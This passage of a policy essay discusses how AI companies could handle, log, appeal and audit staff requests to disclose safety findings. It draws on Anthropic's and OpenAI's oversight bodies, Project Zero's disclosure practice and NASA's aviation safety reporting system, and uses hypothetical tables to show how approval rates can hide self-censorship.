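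That version also required an independent review if Anthropic had "significantly redacted" a report on a "highly capable" model. The July 2026 policy describes such a model as one that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or that comes with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. A heavily redacted report on a less capable model wouldn't require a review, but the Trust could still ask for one.

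These powers are useful for checking a large report a few times a year. But to rule on a researcher's two-page note within ten days, trustees would need a technical adviser, and one trustee would have to be on call.

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee could use that power to make the company publish a test result before a launch. It has less leverage over a finding about a model that customers already use. An appeal route would also have to go straight to the directors, because OpenAI's compliance team currently decides which employee concerns reach them.

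For most companies, a board committee is probably the best body to hear appeals. Directors can order managers to release a document, and they have access to the company's secrets. Because the committee would meet infrequently, one director and an independent expert could hear urgent appeals. Directors still have a duty to the company and may own its shares, so an outside auditor should be able to read the appeals they reject.

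### Forty requests in a quarter

The board needs to see only the totals, the oldest unanswered request and the full text of the most serious refusals. The log should also mark each finding as alarming or reassuring, so that the directors can compare how often each kind is approved.

An AI company could make delays visible while a decision is pending by adapting a practice from Project Zero. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would publish the maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, while keeping the technical details private. The company could let all staff see a similar list of pending requests, with a general subject and the name of whoever has to answer.

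Suppose an AI company's log for one quarter looks like this.

| Kind of request | Requests | Approved at first | Median wait (working days) | Appeals | Refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved facts | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrections of other public errors | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Papers, posts and talks | 12 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Private warnings to developers or governments | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
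| Facts about the company's own conduct | 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 40 | 32 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The company approved 18 of the 26 requests that needed a decision, or 69 per cent, and researchers typically waited nine days for a decision on a paper. If it also counts the 14 pre-approved facts, which needed no decision, it can report that it approved 80 per cent of requests in a median of two days.

Three requests about the company's own conduct are too few to establish a pattern, but the directors should read both refusals. They should also ask why three of the five appeals succeeded. The decision-maker may be too strict, or perhaps only people with very strong cases appeal.

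Even the 69 per cent could be misleading. At another company, staff once made 100 requests a quarter and reviewers approved 32. Staff gradually learned which requests were hopeless and stopped making them. Reviewers now receive 40 requests a quarter and still approve 32. The approval rate has risen from 32 to 80 per cent, but the public learns no more than before.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

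In October 1974 an incident on a United Airlines flight foreshadowed a fatal TWA crash that December, but United had not shared the lesson outside the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975 but received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

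Pilots had many safety problems to report, but the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences. The airline pilots' union argued that the FAA therefore couldn't also be the one to receive their reports. NASA began collecting them instead in 1976.

A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can now send NASA a report. NASA removes the names and returns the strip of the form that identifies the pilot, with a time stamp to prove when the report arrived. It keeps no copy of the strip. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator doesn't use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension on four conditions:

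- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident, and didn't reveal that the person was unqualified
- the FAA hasn't found the person in violation in the previous five years
- the person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation or of when they should have known about it

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names. The FAA said in 2021 that nobody had breached the reporting system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

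The system had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023. It averaged about 400 a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. Its staff had sent 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, but people do act on the alerts. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots wouldn't mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

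The numbers show that pilots trust the system enough to use it, but not how many accidents it has prevented. Air traffic and the ease of reporting have also changed since 1976. The FAA still thinks people need encouragement to report. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes a new order that protects certain safety information shared by industry groups.

AI companies lack several of the conditions that make incident reporting work in aviation. No neutral body with NASA's expertise collects reports from their staff, and the authorities that do take reports, such as California's Attorney General, also enforce the law. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but an AI researcher mostly fears retaliation from their employer, and a regulator can't promise in advance that they won't be fired. Removing names also protects a member of a small safety team less than it protects one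 pilot among many thousands. Finally, an AI safety report may contain trade secrets, unlike a pilot's report of a confusing taxiway sign.

A company can still copy parts of the design. It can give each requester a time-stamped receipt, so that nobody can dispute when the deadline began. It can also promise not to punish anyone who misclassifies a document by mistake and reports the error within ten days. Like the FAA's waiver, that promise should exclude deliberate violations.

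### Finding the requests that nobody made

If a company receives 40 requests from staff to share safety information and approves 80 per cent of them, its directors need other evidence to tell whether staff have stopped asking. Suppose two companies with these same figures each have 200 safety staff, of whom 120 answer an anonymous survey.

| Measure | Healthy process | Staff have stopped asking |
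|---|---|---|
| Requests that got a decision | 40 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 80% |
| Staff who held back a request because they expected a refusal | 6 of 120 | 42 of 120 |
| Requests withdrawn before a decision | 2 | 11 |
| Refusals that an outside auditor finds unjustified | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Serious internal findings that nobody asked to release | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys and private interviews to reach employees who censor themselves. A bad survey result is more informative than a good one, because employees who are afraid to speak up may also not answer. At the second company, 42 of the 200 staff, or 21 per cent, would have held something back even if none of the 80 who didn't answer had. At the first, the figure could be as high as 43 per cent if all 80 who didn't answer stayed silent out of fear. A company can therefore rely on a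 reassuring survey only if nearly everyone answers it, and someone outside the company should run it.

Some people withdraw requests for innocent reasons, such as finding an error in their own paper, so the person running the survey can ask them why. If several say that a manager advised them not to bother, the board has found refusals that were not logged.

The audit gives the same result at both companies because staff at the second no longer submit the requests that reviewers used to refuse unfairly. An audit is better at catching bad reasons for the refusals that reviewers still make. With eight refusals, the auditor can read them all. At a company with 200 refusals a year, 20 of them unjustified, a random sample of 20 has a nearly 90 per cent chance of including at least one unjustified refusal. The auditor has to see the original documents, since a reviewer can easily write a convincing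 reason for withholding something that nobody else will read.

The request log contains only the findings that staff asked to share. To find the ones they never submitted, the auditor can pick ten serious findings from the company's internal test records and check whether anyone asked to share them. Some will have been kept internal for good reasons, but if nobody asked to share seven of the ten, the company would need to explain why. This check works only if staff write their findings down.

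The number of requests can fall for reasons other than fear. Aviation safety reports to NASA dropped from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. An AI company should compare each quarter's requests with the number of safety studies it finished in that quarter.

### Extra delay and harmless disclosures

Managers may object that forms, appeals and audits will slow disclosure, and they could be right, especially about papers that a friendly team lead used to approve in an afternoon. The company can check by comparing the median wait for each kind of request before and after the change. If papers take longer and the hazard reviewers catch no more problems, the company should drop some steps.

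Project Zero has just simplified its disclosure process. Silvanovich reports that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that negotiating over each one was becoming unmanageable. The team has therefore abolished the grace period, and its deadline no longer depends on whether the maker has fixed the flaw. AI companies may face a similar rise in disclosure requests as AI speeds up their safety research, which is another reason to put as much on the pre-approved list as is safe.

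A company could also game the process by releasing dozens of harmless facts. Its approval rate would rise and its median wait would fall, while the important findings remained undisclosed. Publishing the figures separately for each kind of information makes this harder, but a company could still release trivial examples of each kind.

Asking outside readers is a better way to judge the releases than counting them. The company could ask five independent researchers to mark which of the quarter's 35 releases, including the three approved on appeal, changed their estimate of the danger. If they mark only two, the company isn't very open, unless it had little of importance to disclose.

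The auditor's ten serious findings help settle that question. For each one, the auditor can check whether it reached someone outside the company who could act on it, and how long that took. The public doesn't need to see the details. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving boards, and in some cases regulators, the full audit, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The summary could state, for example, that seven of the ten findings reached someone who could use them, in a median of 12 days, and explain why the other three were withheld. If the auditor chooses the ten findings, the company would find it hard to improve these figures by publishing trivia.
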